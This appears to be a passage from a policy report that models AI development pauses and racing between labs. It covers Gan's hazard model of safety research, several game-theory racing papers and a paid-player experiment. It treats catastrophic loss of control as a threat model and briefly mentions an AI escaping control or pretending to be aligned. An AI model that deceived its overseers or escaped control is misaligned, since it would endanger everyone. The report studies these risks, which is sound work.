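The model covers the period from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at practically everything. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over that period. Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows at the rate

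dS/dt = σ × y(s)

where σ is the knowledge gained per month at the usual level of safety effort, and y(s) adjusts for the share of compute, s, that goes to safety. At the usual share of 5 percent, y equals 1. Gan sets σ at 0.086.

The danger at any moment is a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophic loss of control given that none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

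The first term, h(F), is the danger of using an AI of that capability, and it grows with every month of use. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers by the same proportion. A month of work at the usual effort cuts all later danger by about 8 percent (a factor of e^(−0.086) ≈ 0.92).

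If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Suppose the company pauses for m months at the start, continues its usual safety work, and then develops its AI just as it would have without the pause. Ignoring the danger during the pause itself, the total hazard becomes 1.386 × e^(−0.086m). A three-month pause therefore lowers the total to 1.07 and the probability of catastrophe to 66 percent.

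The next table extends the calculation. In the third column, the company moves all its capability-research compute to safety during the pause, which raises the safety share from 5 to 55 percent and makes learning 2.16 times as fast. The last column assumes the usual effort but a starting risk of 25 percent.

| Length of pause | Usual safety effort | Research compute moved to safety | Usual effort, lower starting risk |
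|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 months | 66% | 55% | 20% |
| 6 months | 56% | 37% | 16% |
| 12 months | 39% | 14% | 10% |

A company that stopped research but gave all its compute to customers would learn at half the usual speed. Three months at that speed would lower the risk only from 75 to 70 percent. How the company uses its chips can therefore matter more than how long it pauses, since three months with research compute moved to safety achieve slightly more than six months at the usual effort.

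The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), estimates how much safety research it would take to keep the combined hazard of three companies below about 5 percent a month. The most capable AI in the model has an unprotected hazard 57 times that limit, so safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. With every chip devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months. A three-month pause would therefore allow about one halving, and the company would have to achieve the rest during development.

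### Which numbers are judgements

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The figure of 0.086 looks precise because Gan solved an equation for it, but the equation's main inputs are opinions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | Judgement by the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement by the AI Futures Project |
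| Chance if assessors can cap each company's risk | 40% | Judgement by the AI Futures Project |
| What such a cap amounts to | A 12-month pause at the start | Gan's assumption |
| Danger in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters of the total | Gan's assumption |
| Safety knowledge that still works on stronger AI | All of it | Gan's assumption |
| Safety knowledge gained per month | 0.086 | Fitted to the inputs above |

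Gan chose the monthly rate so that a 12-month pause would take the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The 39 percent in the earlier table comes from the same judgement and is slightly lower because the table leaves out the danger during the pause. The values for three and six months are interpolated between two opinions, on a curve that assumes each month of pause removes the same fraction of the remaining danger.

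Small changes to the rate have large effects. If safety research were a quarter less productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the risk in Gan's model would be 86 percent at full speed and 60 percent after a 12-month pause. If safety research were twice as productive, the figures would be 32 and 6 percent. Estimates of the starting risk also vary. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of a misaligned takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk leaves the proportional benefit of a pause unchanged but makes the absolute gain much smaller.

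Greenblatt's figures imply a slower rate. For the risk to fall from his 75 percent to his 7 percent in ten years, safety knowledge would have to grow by about 0.025 a month, less than a third of Gan's rate. A three-month pause would then lower the risk only from 75 to 72 percent. The comparison is rough, because some of the 7 percent may come from the chance that an international agreement breaks down, and the first months of safety work probably achieve more than the last. But a constant rate that fits one year can't be assumed to hold for ten, and the benefit of three months could be well below the table's figure. If alignment turned out to be very easy or practically impossible, a pause would change the risk little for any growth rate in this range.

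### Early or late

Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt the roadmap's late pause. The value of one more month is

v = m × A − w

where m is now the knowledge gained in that month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the danger of another month with the present AI. At the start of the period, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Later on, A shrinks because the company has already run through much of the danger, and w grows because the AI in use is more dangerous. Gan finds that at the usual effort the value turns negative just before month 16 of 18. After that, standing still adds more risk than the new knowledge removes.

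The roadmap relies on stronger AI making safety research more productive, which the basic model leaves out. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause during which research compute moves to safety. If productivity triples over the period, starting the pause immediately is still best. If productivity stays the same but half of all safety knowledge stops working by the time the AI reaches the top of the range, the best start moves to about month 2, with practically no gain over starting immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only when both are true. The best start is then month 9, and the pause reduces the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate start.

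The two accounts are closer than they look, because Gan's model starts only once AI has automated software engineering. An "early" pause in the model therefore comes after the roadmap's preparation phase, and might coincide with the roadmap's pause if that AI is nearly good enough for a handoff. The accounts differ on the months between automated software engineering and top human expertise. Because faster research alone is not enough in the model, a company that plans to keep scaling through those months needs evidence both that its AI will make safety research far more productive and that what it could learn now would not carry over to later systems.

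### Spending three of the four months

The hypothetical company spends three of its four usable months on the pause and keeps one for after the handoff. With so little time, it should have its tests built and its human reviewers ready before the pause starts. It begins the pause when its AI reaches the minimum capability for a handoff, or sooner if it cannot contain the system or finds that its safety results already carry over well to stronger models. It also has to check its lead again that day, since the six-month lead it measured earlier may have changed.

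The AI Futures Project judges that a three-month pause with the usual safety effort would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent, and that moving the research compute to safety would lower it to 55 percent. The company would also benefit after the pause because its compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so after three months the company could develop its AI at the original pace with 35 percent of its chips instead of 50. If it used the freed chips for safety, it would learn about one and a half times as fast as usual for the rest of the period.

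Spending the fourth month on the pause too, instead of holding it in reserve, would lower the risk from 55 to about 48 percent. The reserve could still be the better choice. Suppose the AI systems have a 90 percent chance of coping after the handoff with a month in reserve, and the risk that they fail to cope is separate from the risk in Gan's model. Then keeping the month lowers the overall risk if their chance of coping without it is below about 79 percent. Nobody can estimate that chance well today. If a competitor's surprise release shortened the company's three-month pause by a month, the risk in Gan's model would go back up from 55 to about 62 percent.

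## Testing whether fewer rivals means less racing

The three-month pause makes the hypothetical company safer only if the company is willing to take it. Economists and AI researchers have studied whether racing pressure eases as rivals drop out, using game-theory models in which developers trade safety for speed. In most of these models, a lone developer is safest. The results differ much more on what happens when the number of developers falls only from four to three or two.

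### The gap to the second team

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

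Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, and the leader can afford a safety level of

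s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Capability and safety share one scale, so Δ = 1 is a lead just long enough to cover the delay from complete safety. If complete safety would delay the hypothetical company by twelve months, its four usable months of lead make Δ one third. At full enmity, the company chooses s = 0.33 and runs a 67 percent risk of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would cut that risk to 33 percent.

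The number of teams does not appear in the formula. Extra teams matter because they make it more likely that two strong teams will be close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, where a higher μ means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the average risk is 42 percent for two teams, 53 percent for three and 61 percent for four. A lone team would have zero risk because nobody could overtake it, so it would choose complete safety. This result assumes that a team can always make its AI completely safe by taking enough time, but a real developer could take all the time it wanted and still misjudge its AI.

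More teams can even lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the big risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. When capability matters less, extra teams raise the risk here too.

Developers could also reduce enmity without removing anybody from the race. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing is then less bad for a firm, because it values some of what the winner's donations pay for. Suppose the winner gives away half, and rivals consider the donated half only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Starting from full enmity, the pledge reduces e from 1 to 0.56 and raises the company's safety level from 0.33 to 0.6. Bova and colleagues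 find that firms gain most from the pledge when the race is most dangerous, but they recognise that a winner might be powerful enough to break its promise.

### What each rival adds to the pressure

Gan's model, which put a value on the company's pause, also covers competing laboratories. Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it, and calls this amount the hurdle.

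There are N equal laboratories. If no catastrophe happens, each keeps a business worth B and one of them also wins a commercial prize, Π. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out everyone's stake. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, which corresponds to a contest sensitivity, κ, of 0.075. The hurdle follows in four steps:

1. Let V be the fall in the industry's total hazard when every laboratory slows by a month. A laboratory that slows alone achieves only V/N.
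2. The delay costs it r, its monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive later.
3. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize by κ(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of its whole stake, this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.
4. The laboratory accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition

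V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

One r in this formula is the laboratory's own impatience. The other (N − 1)r arises because a laboratory that slows alone removes only its own part of the danger but pays the full cost of waiting. The last term is the contest for the prize. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and the prize at three times B, which gives these results:

| Laboratories | Impatience | Shared danger | Contest | Hurdle (% a month) | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
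|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 15 months | 81% |

Gan derives the formula for two or more laboratories, but the top row sets N to 1, which leaves only r. The hurdle is also r under a common rule, which in the model is a single limit on research that maximises the laboratories' joint value. A rule that actually bound three laboratories would therefore make them as safe as removing two of them would.

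The 75 percent risk for three laboratories is again the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan chose κ so that three racing laboratories would develop at full speed. The other rows depend on how decisive a head start is. Halving κ lowers the risk with three laboratories to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the risk to 81 percent.

The table also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure peaks at three laboratories and then eases. Total risk still rises with each added laboratory, from one to five, in Gan's calculations, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

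Gan also removes the two sources of pressure separately while keeping all three laboratories. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If each laboratory instead had to take full account of the danger from its own research, but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Stopping speed from determining who wins the prize would therefore achieve most of the safety gain from having a single laboratory.

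The case for fewer rivals is weaker when AI is less dangerous. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, the hurdle for three laboratories is only 1.7 percent a month. A common rule, or a single laboratory, would cut the risk to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to the level the rule would set, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. If the laboratory cuts its research only to 10 percent of compute, the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do the same. The three laboratories start out even, so these figures apply better to a careful company with close rivals than to one that is well ahead.

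### What a lone laboratory leaves out

Without rivals, the hurdle is just the laboratory's discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month, or only 3 percent a year. Less patient owners would accept more risk. In Gan's model, a lone laboratory that discounted the future at 9 percent a year would run a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, twice the figure in the table. At a discount rate of 33 percent a year, the risk would also be 33 percent.

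A lone laboratory also counts only its own losses, which in Gan's model are the future profits it would lose in a catastrophe. Suppose other people have nine times as much to lose and gain nothing from getting AI sooner. Someone who counted their losses too would accept a month's delay to reduce the danger by 0.025 percent, a tenth of the 0.25 percent the laboratory would require.

In reality other people do gain from getting useful AI sooner, and a monopolist ignores that too. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the two omissions cancel, and the monopolist picks the best release date for society, only if its share of the damage equals its share of the benefits. If consumers gain twice as much as the company earns, the company should have to pay for a third of any harm.

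Suppose a company must decide once whether to release an AI, with no time for testing. If it would lose ten times its profit should the AI prove unsafe, it will go ahead when the chance of that is below 9 percent. If consumers would gain twice the company's profit but society would lose 300 times that profit, the release is worthwhile for society only when the chance is below 1 percent. A monopolist would therefore release the AI at any risk between 1 and 9 percent, even without a rival. The company gets a third of the total gain, so its threshold would match society's only if it also bore a third of the loss, and no company could pay that much for a global catastrophe.

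### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry whose firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Because the pool stays the same size when the number of firms changes, this is a closer test of a merger than Gan's comparison, in which a laboratory's compute disappears with the laboratory.

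They also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for each of them. With fewer firms, the expected value is positive, even after allowing for the danger. When UChicago Harris (2026) presented the research, Dziuda explained that a firm that stays out of the race still suffers the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Two of the three economists work at Harris, a policy school.

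A firm that would not build AGI alone may build it if rivals are already doing so. Suppose winning is worth 20 to a firm if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing one. A lone firm would expect to lose 4 by building it. If two rivals are building it regardless, a firm that stays out expects to lose 20. Joining them for a one-in-three chance of winning reduces that loss to 14.7, provided that a third entrant leaves the danger unchanged. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* concludes that two players race as if the danger did not exist, however large the catastrophe.

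Extra money and compute always bring AGI closer. They also make it safer if the field is below the critical size, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but they make it more dangerous if the field is above that size. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. But the economists also see merit in adding a cautious, publicly funded project, which could encourage private firms to take more care. That project would be one more competitor, so the kind of developer can matter as much as the number.

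### Why two rivals might be worse than four

A year earlier, one of the three economists had published a model in which two is the most dangerous number of competitors. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger in the contest that follows, but if any developer passes an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. When risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

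P = 1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + v/N)/(αv)].

Here v is the value of winning to the most reckless developer divided by the harm from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly a small advantage affects who wins. Suppose v = 0.1 and α = 30, which means that a 1 percent stronger AI improves a developer's odds against a rival by 35 percent. The risk is then 42 percent with two developers, 39 percent with three, 35 percent with four and 21 percent with ten. A lone developer has nobody to beat, so it stays within the limits it knows to be safe.

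With many rivals, a slightly stronger AI is less likely to win the whole contest, so a developer gains less by loosening the restrictions but would still lose about as much in a catastrophe. This result describes the best case, because Polborn's model also always has an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible.

Polborn and Gan disagree because they make different assumptions about what causes the danger. In Gan's model every laboratory adds to it, so the more laboratories there are, the less any one of them improves safety by slowing down. In Polborn's model the danger depends only on the most reckless developer. A developer that goes further than the rest causes the entire increase in danger, whether it has one rival or nine. Gan's assumption fits better if each laboratory's systems could escape control for separate reasons. Polborn's fits better if all the laboratories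 use much the same methods and the first to reach some level of capability finds out whether that level is deadly.

### When rivals can see each other stop

The developers in Gan's and Polborn's models choose a policy once and cannot react to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms watch each other, and each keeps improving its technology until it stops for good. Only pushing the frontier further creates danger. A monopolist stops once the percentage increase in profit from another step is smaller than the chance that the step destroys everything.

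Two firms always go at least as far as the monopolist. But if each can see immediately when the other stops, they go no further than the point where a firm would stop if it thought its rival had already frozen its technology. A firm that reaches this point can safely stop first, because its rival will see that it has stopped and have no reason to continue.

Fudenberg and Koh find that the two limits are close together in several standard models of competition. If a rival's progress always cuts a firm's profit by the same percentage, however advanced the firm's own technology is, the limits coincide and removing the rival would not improve safety. In Gan's model, by contrast, the risk falls from 53 percent with two laboratories to 6 percent with one. Part of the difference may arise because Gan's laboratories cannot respond to each other, which Gan lists as a limitation of the model.

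Two firms reach the good result only if they have reliable information and trust each other. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, they can get stuck in the race permanently, and disaster is then certain. The same can happen if each thinks the other is too likely to keep racing no matter what it sees. A government that can verify what rival laboratories are doing therefore gains less from merging them than one that cannot.

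### Competition that makes developers safer

Gan finds that complete openness would also end the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer affect who won the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance the frontier for all of them, so each laboratory would have to weigh all the danger its research created. The hurdle would fall to r and the risk to 6 percent, with all three laboratories still operating.

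This is almost the opposite of the single-leader plan, and it would be hard to carry out. A laboratory that published a few months late would keep a head start, and one that kept some findings private would again have a reason to race. Foreign rivals could also read whatever the laboratories published, so openness on this scale is incompatible with keeping dangerous capabilities from others.

A second company can also make the first more patient. Choi and colleagues study two companies that can either release an AI immediately or test it for one period first. The early mover keeps a larger share of the market later, but it has to pay if its AI does harm. Suppose that harm would cost a company ten times its profit, an early mover would keep 70 percent of the market, testing is perfect, and the two AIs are either both safe or both unsafe. With both periods counting equally, their formulas give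 these choices:

| Chance that the AI is unsafe | One company | Two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9.1% | Releases immediately | Both release immediately |
| 9.1 to 10.7% | Tests first | Both release immediately |
| 10.7 to 12.3% | Tests first | Both release or both test, each for fear of being left behind or alone |
| Above 12.3% | Tests first | Both test first |

The second company makes a difference only when the risk is between 9.1 and 12.3 percent. If an early mover could keep 90 percent of the market, this range would extend to about 15 percent.

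When tests are unreliable and the two AIs are likely to share the same faults, each company may prefer to let the other release first and learn from what happens. Sometimes only one releases early, or neither does, even though they would earn more in total if both did. Choi and colleagues treat this as a loss of profit, but it also means fewer untested systems reach the public. In their model, a company can withdraw an unsafe AI after one period of harm, an assumption that is reasonable for a faulty medical assistant but not for an AI that has escaped human control.

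Competition can also directly increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies firms that build products on another company's language model, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. Accidents like bad legal advice raise a firm's costs and let its rivals take its customers. Competing firms therefore spend more on preventing accidents than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Three competing firms selling similar products might collect about one and a half times as much safety data as they would if they coordinated.

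Tsoy's result does not mean that adding firms always helps. Each extra competitor reduces the others' profits, which reduces how much each is willing to spend on safety. The company that supplies the underlying model may also spend too little on safety, because it receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and customers can notice a chatbot's bad advice much more easily than they can notice that an AI is only pretending to be aligned.

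### Merging the two domestic competitors

Merging the hypothetical company with its two domestic competitors would turn four developers into two. In Gan's model, this lowers the risk from 81 to 53 percent, while in the Polborn example it raises the risk from 35 to 42 percent. In both cases the risk remains far higher than with a lone developer, because the contest continues as long as one rival is left.

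Armstrong and colleagues' formula helps to show what the merger's effect depends on. They give all teams the same enmity, but the calculation also works for each rival separately, and the leader's safety cannot exceed Δ/e for any of them. Suppose again that complete safety takes twelve months, that the domestic competitors are four usable months behind with an enmity of 0.5, and that the foreign one has an enmity of 1.

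If the foreign competitor is also four months behind, it already limits the company's safety to 33 percent, and merging the others changes nothing. If it is nine months behind, the merger raises the company's safety from 67 to 75 percent. But if the merger alarmed the foreign competitor and it cut its lag by two months, the company's safety would fall to 58 percent, lower than before the merger.

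## Testing whether a dominant leader still feels pressed

In practice, a leading developer has to guess how close its rivals are, although most racing models assume it knows. It will slow down only if it is confident that none of them is close.

### Why the pressure can outlast the race

A leader cannot see its rivals' unreleased models. It also has to allow for theft and for a rival suddenly discovering a better method. A longer lead gives some protection against such a discovery but much less against theft, because a more advanced model is more worth stealing.

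The leader also answers to people who can point to a challenger, however distant. In September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress, President Trump replied that the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too.

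The US already led in both models and compute, but neither politician said how large a lead would be enough. If being ahead is itself the reason to keep going, a twelve-month lead may not relieve the pressure any more than a six-month lead would.

### When a leader would let its rival catch up

In Fudenberg and Koh's racing model, described earlier, a firm that stopped could never restart. Their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

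There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the danger may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. A firm that pauses there stays in danger until safety catches up. Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances, with α larger than β.

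Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms go at full speed forever. The pacing pattern has these rules:

- A firm that is behind always races.
- The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, which may be zero, and then pauses until safety or the rival catches up.
- Firms that are level advance together at the speed of the threshold. If they are slightly above it, they wait for it. If they are far above it, they race.

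Which pattern can last depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes above the threshold. Suppose that racing for a year adds 40 percent to a firm's profit, that a rival's racing takes away 30 percent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The three regions are then:

| Hazard | In this example | Stable pattern |
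|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 5 to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 20% a year | Pacing only |

A firm that slows down enough for safety work to keep up loses 20 percentage points of profit growth a year. If its rival slows down too, it gets 15 of them back, for a net loss of 5. So when the hazard is between 5 and 20 percent, each firm would prefer that both slow down, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.

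In this middle region, a leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, one firm is slightly ahead. If the rival will slow down once the two are level, the leader does best to wait for it, and both stay safe from then on. If the rival will keep racing, waiting is worth 0.3396 to the leader (in units of its current profit) and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader races even though it gains only 1.5 percent by doing so.

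A longer lead can make the leader less willing to slow down. In the example with limits of 5 and 20 percent, suppose the hazard is 6 percent a year, the firms' discount rate is 12 percent, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that a leader four months ahead slows down but one six months ahead keeps racing, even if both are sure that the rival would slow down after drawing level. The leader's choice changes at a lead of about five and a half months. If the leader moves at half speed, a rival needs eight months to close a four-month gap and a year to close a six-month gap, and the rival's progress reduces the leader's profits throughout.

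This is the reverse of what the single-leader argument predicts, but it depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that both firms have the same top speed, so slowing down always means giving up the lead. A leader with far more compute could slow down and stay ahead. The second is that safety advances at a fixed rate, so the leader cannot use a pause to accelerate it, which is the main thing supporters want a leader to do.

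Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the limits in the example would fall from 5 and 20 percent to 2.5 and 10 percent. But a leader far above the threshold races forever, because waiting for safety would take too long and be dangerous throughout. A developer that neglects safety early may therefore have less reason to pause later.

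### Progress that rivals can hide

In another version of the game, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, L, when the rival deploys its model. A firm can then break an understanding that both will pace, and race unseen until the delay ends. This gives it a hidden lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of pacing as a fraction of racing speed. If the delay is six months and pacing is half as fast as racing, the hidden lead is three months. The other firm can race in response, but it never closes the gap.

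The length of the delay affects whether pacing survives only when the hazard is in a middle range. Pacing fails below that range and survives above it, however long the delay. Within the range, pacing can survive delays up to a certain length. With the same illustrative numbers, that limit is about eleven months at a hazard of 6 percent a year, but only about two months at 5.2 percent, so secrecy matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint.

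Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators track their internal research, which would shorten the delay. Their model may understate the problem because it assumes that a hidden system has no effect until the firm deploys it. A real laboratory can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, so its hidden lead could grow faster than the formula implies.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also study races in which developers have incomplete information about one another's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh describe that paper as a study of how this uncertainty affects investment in safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, uncertainty need not make strong teams reckless, but secrecy does more harm in Fudenberg and Koh's game, where each firm's restraint depends on its ability to catch the other cheating.

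### An experiment with paid players

The models assume that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same moment:

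| Own choice | Payoff if the rival is Safe | Payoff if the rival is Unsafe | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 steps |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe choices, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe.

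The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected fewer Unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the share was about 56 percent in both groups. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the group with a 10 percent maximum risk after seeing unexpected behaviour in the first results, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

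The size of the prize helps explain why a high maximum risk deterred so few people, since it made even a small lead worth a lot of risk when players were level. Suppose two players in the 90 percent group choose Safe for nine rounds. They tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright, with a 10 percent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 units.

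The other findings came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers had not predicted. The clearest is that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after a rival had chosen it. Players whose first choice was Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it again later.

The effect of falling behind, which is in the paper's title, is much less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind was associated with about 27 to 34 percent higher odds of an Unsafe choice, depending on the statistical model. The p-values in three models were 0.048, 0.064 and 0.113, so only one met the usual 0.05 threshold. In simpler models that ignore how the effect varies with the previous round, the estimate is in the opposite direction. The researchers also warn that these are associations, since every choice depends on the whole history of the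 game.

Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting Safe and the other Unsafe. The model reproduces the difference between the groups, but the researchers chose its settings to fit the same data, so it adds little independent support.

The experiment provides little evidence about how a dominant leader would behave. Every player had a rival, so there is no solo player to compare them with. Players started level and could gain at most half a step per round, which kept most races close. Each player saw the other's choices, progress and accumulated risk, so they always knew how close their rival was. Setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

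### How Chinese commentators read the call to slow down

A leader considering a slowdown has to predict what its rival will do, partly from what people in the rival's country say. The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Qi that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to do so while it kept going.

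Other commentators saw a commercial motive. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing technology research institute, described the proposal as an attempt to turn a short-lived technical lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers.

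These readings have some basis in Amodei's essay. Alongside his call for restraint, he supported chip export controls and action against distillation, and he argued that democracies must keep their lead. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that China was being asked to accept second place. American supporters of a single leader openly say much the same thing.

The objections continued into December, when Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

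In Fudenberg and Koh's game, followers always race, so a racing follower does not rule out pacing. The leader needs to know whether the rival would slow down after catching up, and the Chinese statements do not show whether it would. A state-backed newspaper chooses which experts to quote, and a country that is behind has good reason to reject limits until it has caught up. But an American leader that already expects China to keep racing will probably take such statements as confirmation. People in China who hear Trump promise to stay ahead have the same reason to distrust an American pause.

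### Reasons for haste that need no rival

A leader with no challenger still has financial commitments. Global Times, citing media reports, says that Anthropic plans to raise $100 billion from its stock market listing and has agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That contract alone would cost about $3.75 billion during a three-month pause. The newspaper uses the figures to question Anthropic's motives, but any company with such commitments would feel financial pressure. A developer can keep selling its existing models while it pauses research, so at first it would lose growth more than income, though investors who paid for growth might still object.

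Impatience also encourages a developer to rush, as it did with Gan's lone laboratory. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, this happens when the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because an impatient firm cares less about the greater dangers later in a race.

The most serious reason for haste is that people die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. A three-month delay would span about 15 million deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400. When x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases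 life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

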